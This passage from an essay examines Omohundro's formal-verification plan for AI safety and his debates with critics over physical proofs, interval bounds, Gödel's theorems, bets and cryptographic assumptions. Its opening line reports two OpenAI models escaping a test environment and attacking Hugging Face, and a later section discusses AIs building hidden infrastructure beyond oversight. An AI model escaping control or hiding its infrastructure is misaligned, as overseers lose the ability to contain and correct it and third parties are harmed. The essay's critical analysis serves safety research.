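The essay is about a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Omohundro is not known to have commented on the incident.

### The speed of repair

AI can also find flaws for defenders, but somebody still has to fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The backlog is clearly large, though maintainers may have fixed some of the others without anyone updating the ledger.

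Omohundro could reasonably take this as an argument for his plan. Fixing flaws one at a time may never catch up with AI that keeps finding more, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. But the backlog also suggests that carrying out his plan will be slow. Fixing a flaw often means changing a few lines, while a verified replacement requires a new specification, program and proof, and the same overworked maintainers then have to adopt it.

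### How the forecasts turned out

The experts were right about theorem proving, and Omohundro was right that attackers would turn to open models. He was too early in suggesting that o1 might be the event that enabled verified software. A year after o1's release, GPT-5 could solve fewer than one in five of the Lean tasks. Models that reason at length, as o1 did, have since solved most of the small tasks.

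His prediction of a flood of safety applications has failed so far. AI reached the level he was waiting for, but no flood followed in 2026. He set no deadline, and AI has been good at writing verified programs for less than a year, so the applications may still come. The delay does show that he overestimated how much the difficulty of producing proofs was holding them back. Proofs have become much easier to produce, but writing good specifications and replacing old systems are still slow.

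Two other expectations are still open. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected provably safe systems to become routine partly through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that people will be able to turn a larger share of what networks know into verified code as the networks become more intelligent. The benchmarks don't test this, because the models write new programs instead of extracting what a network has learned.

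Omohundro suspects that it will take disasters to bring large changes, and this may soon be tested. In *Cyber chief*, a notice from November 2026, the NCSC warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If such attacks succeed, the response will show whether a disaster is enough to make governments and companies pay for verified systems rather than just install more patches.

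## Whether proofs can make real systems safe: his exchanges with critics

Proofs that are easy to produce are useful for safety only if they guarantee something about the real world. Several people who debated Omohundro in 2024 accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but doubted that a proof about a mathematical model could protect a laboratory, a bridge or an election.

### Proofs about physical machines

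Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs work on symbols and rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Engineers' models of drones and bridges therefore give estimates rather than guarantees. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out design errors in a computer system that helped it land, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

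He considered biology harder still. He argued that to prove a new virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state, and mapping one cubic millimeter of human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

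Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws of physics fully describe everyday conditions. Physicists have tested these laws up to particle energies of about 100 billion electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. An attacker would need extraordinary equipment to get outside the range where the laws hold.

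Another commenter objected that knowing the laws is different from being able to calculate with them. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, the commenter argued, could not work out how water freezes under pressure without experiments. This objection matters more for Omohundro's plan than whether the laws are complete. He acknowledged that engineers get many of their numbers, such as the fatigue load of a ball bearing, partly from tests. A proof about a machine depends on those numbers and on the machine's parts matching them.

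Omohundro then gave the example of bridges, which engineers design by precise rules and which often stand for centuries. He said AI could write the rules in Lean and prove that a new design follows them. A commenter replied that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs that cover everything a specified kind of adversary could do. That is a reasonable goal, but it requires new rules, so the success of existing bridges is little evidence that anyone can achieve it.

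He also moved closer to Dickson on guarantees. Discussing the container ship that lost power and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, Omohundro wrote that "we can't prevent physical failures", but that engineers can put a limit on their probability and on the damage. If a ship has two generators that each fail on one voyage in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one voyage in a million. But if contaminated fuel can stop both generators, the true risk could be far higher, even though the proof is still valid for a model that assumes independent failures.

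The case for proof is stronger when attackers can reach a system only through a network. Omohundro pointed out that engineers then need to prove only that the software is secure. Dickson's Mars figures are a poor guide here, because a hacker can't cause most of the things that destroy a spacecraft.

As an example of a mixed system, one commenter cited ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose design researchers have partly verified. Another commenter noted that the proof assumes the planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Omohundro accepted that people will probably have to combine proven parts in unproven ways for some time, though he considers every unproven part a potential vulnerability.

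### Bounds instead of simulations

Dickson's estimate of the work involved assumes that a proof about a body or machine requires a detailed simulation. Omohundro replied to a similar objection with the example of a weight on a spring. Let the weight have mass *m* and the spring stiffness *k*. When the weight is a distance *x* from its resting point and moving at speed *v*, its total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

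The weight loses exactly as much kinetic energy as the spring stores, so E never changes. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² can't exceed E, and the distance *x* can't exceed √(2E/k).

With a spring stiffness of 200 newtons per meter and an energy of 1 joule, the weight can move at most 10 centimeters from its resting point. This limit holds indefinitely, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path to establish it. Friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds. But if someone pushes the weight and raises its energy to 4 joules, the limit doubles to 20 centimeters, so a safety proof would also need to limit the push.

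The example shows that Dickson's simulations aren't always necessary, but not that a virus or a neural network has a simple quantity like energy that limits the harm it can do. When a commenter doubted that such simplifications exist for neural networks, Omohundro agreed that their behavior is hard to predict in detail, but maintained that people can constrain it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubted that anyone would prove useful bounds for machine learning methods, partly because graphics chips don't always produce exactly the same result from the same calculation. Omohundro answered that a proof can work without the exact result by tracking an interval that is certain to contain it and showing that this interval doesn't overlap the unsafe region.

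The intervals can become far too wide. Omohundro illustrated this with the function x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1.

Splitting the interval narrows the range. The method gives a range from −½ to ½ whether x is between 0 and ½ or between ½ and 1. With 100 pieces, the range shrinks to between −0.01 and 0.01. This is manageable for one input, but splitting each of ten inputs into 100 pieces produces 100¹⁰ combinations, or 100 billion billion.

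Omohundro noted that better methods recognize that both x's are the same number, and that AI theorem provers might find the true bound. A commenter replied that tracking every such connection in a large language model would take exponential time. Omohundro conceded that bounding these models may not be fruitful, and turned instead to gatekeepers, for which the AI has to supply a simpler program and a proof.

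The commenter thought that imposing this condition on every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". This is a serious problem for products such as self-driving cars. A short program can open valves in the right order, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably recognizes a pedestrian. The car would have to rely on a neural network for that, and a proof about its braking would depend on the network detecting the pedestrian.

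### What Gödel's theorem guarantees

Omohundro has also argued that proof is unavoidable. He wrote that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees "a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds" for a system. If so, a system that cannot be proved safe must be unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro also use this argument to support their claim that powerful AI will be able to find the flaws in unverified systems.

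The theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that are true in every model of the axioms, meaning every mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. A safety property is about one particular system and can hold there without holding in every model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be proved. Omohundro stated the theorem correctly in another comment.

A program that controls a valve shows the difference. Releasing the valve's contents would be harmful. Since a proof is a string of symbols, the program can number all possible proofs and check them one by one:

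```
n := 1
while true:
    if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms:
        open the valve
    n := n + 1
```

If the axioms are consistent, no proof of 0 = 1 exists, so the valve stays closed forever and the program is safe. But no one can prove this from the axioms, because such a proof would also prove that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent axioms that a computer can list and that are strong enough for basic arithmetic.

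This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem. The axioms also have strange models that contain extra "numbers" beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in some of them an extra number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The valve opens in those models but never in reality. Adding an axiom that says the original axioms are consistent would make the program's safety easy to prove, but somebody could then write a similar program that searches for a contradiction in the larger set of axioms.

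Nobody would control a real valve this way. Real computers also have limited memory, so a proof could in principle check every state of a fully specified machine. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a proof is short enough for anyone to find or check. A system that can't be proved safe may still have no flaw to exploit, since no attacker could make the program above open the valve.

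Omohundro has a better argument about the halting problem, which critics often cite. This is Turing's result that no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop. Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design their own to be verifiable. For example, if a search might take an unpredictable amount of time, the programmer can set a time limit and a safe default. Similarly, if the valve program stopped after checking a million numbers, a proof could cover all million cases.

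Chip design suggests how difficult this can be. A commenter who knew the field noted that companies have strong reasons to verify chips, since they can't easily fix one after selling it. Even so, they can formally verify only small parts of a design. In one case, proving that a circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computing, even after the researchers had split up the problem. Omohundro replied that the software had relied on brute force, and that AI could instead formalize the engineers' reasons for thinking the chip works. AI's recent progress makes this more plausible than it was in 2024, but the approach works only if those reasons are correct and complete.

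### The bets he declined

The summary by bgold ends with 14 projects that could advance the plan. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that some of them would fail. He supported the research but thought its advocates were too enthusiastic about formal verification. He particularly doubted the project to design a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked.

Omohundro declined to bet, saying he wasn't predicting that the projects would happen. That is a fair reason to refuse a bet on whether anyone will attempt them. But he also wrote that he saw no "huge barriers" to doing them, and Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss bets that would count only if somebody made a registered attempt. Such a bet would have tested Omohundro's claim without requiring him to predict what others would work on.

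One of Omohundro's co-authors on the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against $10,000. To stay in the bet, the co-author needs a verified design and at least three manufactured locks by the end of 2026. Experts then have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one of the locks. At these odds, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above about 9%. The co-author later put that chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

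The lock is a good test because the proof needs a definition of picking. A commenter asked whether it would cover an electronic key that senses the lock and adjusts its own shape. Omohundro answered that any security claim applies only to a specified class of attackers, and that the most important systems should resist any attack the laws of physics allow.

### Harm, voting and human values

Omohundro thinks simple rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Some of his examples concern the program itself, such as never reading memory outside its assigned area. Others concern the world, such as robots not harming people. A programmer can state the first kind of rule exactly, but a rule against harming people needs a definition of harm and a way to detect it.

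Even harm to other software is difficult to rule out. A critic accepted that a proof could show that a program resists attack, but not that a proof could show the program would never trigger an unknown flaw in a database elsewhere on the internet. Such a proof would have to cover every system that the program might affect. Omohundro's plan partly avoids this problem by protecting the database instead of proving that every program is harmless to it.

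Another commenter asked what would stop an AI from building its own infrastructure in a hidden place, perhaps underground. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". The future he wants requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that happens the most dangerous. He suggested a network of sensors that provably report only specified activities. He thought countries might accept this in a treaty because their other activities would stay secret. But he added that he didn't understand the dynamics very well yet.

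Wei Dai, drawing on his experience in cryptography, asked whether Omohundro expected to formalize social systems and the properties people want from them. Dai doubted that philosophers understood human values well enough, or would in time. Omohundro replied that in the next few years, he expected AI to attack voting, banking and communication faster than people could respond. AI would have to defend these systems, and it would need rules. He thought hostile AI would probably exploit those rules unless they were formal and proven to withstand specified attacks. He wanted researchers to start working out which attacks to cover and what the rules should guarantee.

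He agreed that people will face important philosophical questions in the long term, but he thought they should build reliable ways to settle them later rather than try to settle them all now. He suggested formalizing methods such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, so that people can be confident that future institutions follow them. He also thought provable contracts could help when everyone would benefit from cooperating but each person gains by cheating. The hardware could hold all parties to an agreement at once and account for harm to others.

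Quadratic voting shows what such a proof would cover. Voters spend credits on the issues they care about, and the number of credits required is the square of the number of votes, so ten votes on one issue take 100 credits. A proof can guarantee that the software deducts the right number of credits and counts the votes correctly. But someone with two accounts can cast five votes from each, using only 50 credits in total. The guarantee is of little use unless each person has only one account, which is a fact about the world that the software can't prove.

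Dai replied that proving a voting system correct is far less ambitious than making society safe from superhuman AI. Omohundro said that these modest steps were only the beginning, because people can't rely on more advanced agreements until the hardware and software they depend on are secure. His answer avoids the need to formalize human values, but it leaves the hardest decisions to voters, and secure voting doesn't ensure that they choose well.

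### Unproved assumptions

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that a formal model and specification only move the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem can still help, because a list of assumptions is easier to examine than a neural network, but a false assumption can invalidate every proof that depends on it.

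Omohundro conceded this in a comment about cryptography. Much of the field depends on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, so cryptographers' proofs assume that they do. He considered the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, "much dicier". One is that finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, which would no longer hold against a powerful enough quantum computer.

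He recommended making as few assumptions as possible, and pointed to methods that don't depend on any problem being hard to compute. In the simplest, the sender combines a message with a secret random key of the same length and never uses the key again. An eavesdropper learns nothing beyond the message's length, even with unlimited computing power. But both people need to share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send.

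On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that this problem is real. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Bloomingbit, in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), relayed a Financial Times report that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard based on factoring.

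Outsiders can't tell which assumptions have failed until the companies publish the details, but the announcement supports Omohundro's warning. A proof that software carries out an encryption algorithm correctly offers no protection if the algorithm is weak. His own plan is vulnerable too, because provable contracts depend on cryptographic keys and signatures. If an attacker could forge the biosafety board's signature, a DNA synthesizer would accept a dangerous sequence as approved, even if every proof about its software were correct.

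The companies wrote that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Those standards also rest on unproved assumptions, and in 2024 Omohundro said that people still had considerable doubts about them. Designers of provable contracts would therefore need a secure way to replace the cryptography in machines already in use. If the old signatures were no longer trustworthy, the machines would need another way to recognize a genuine update.
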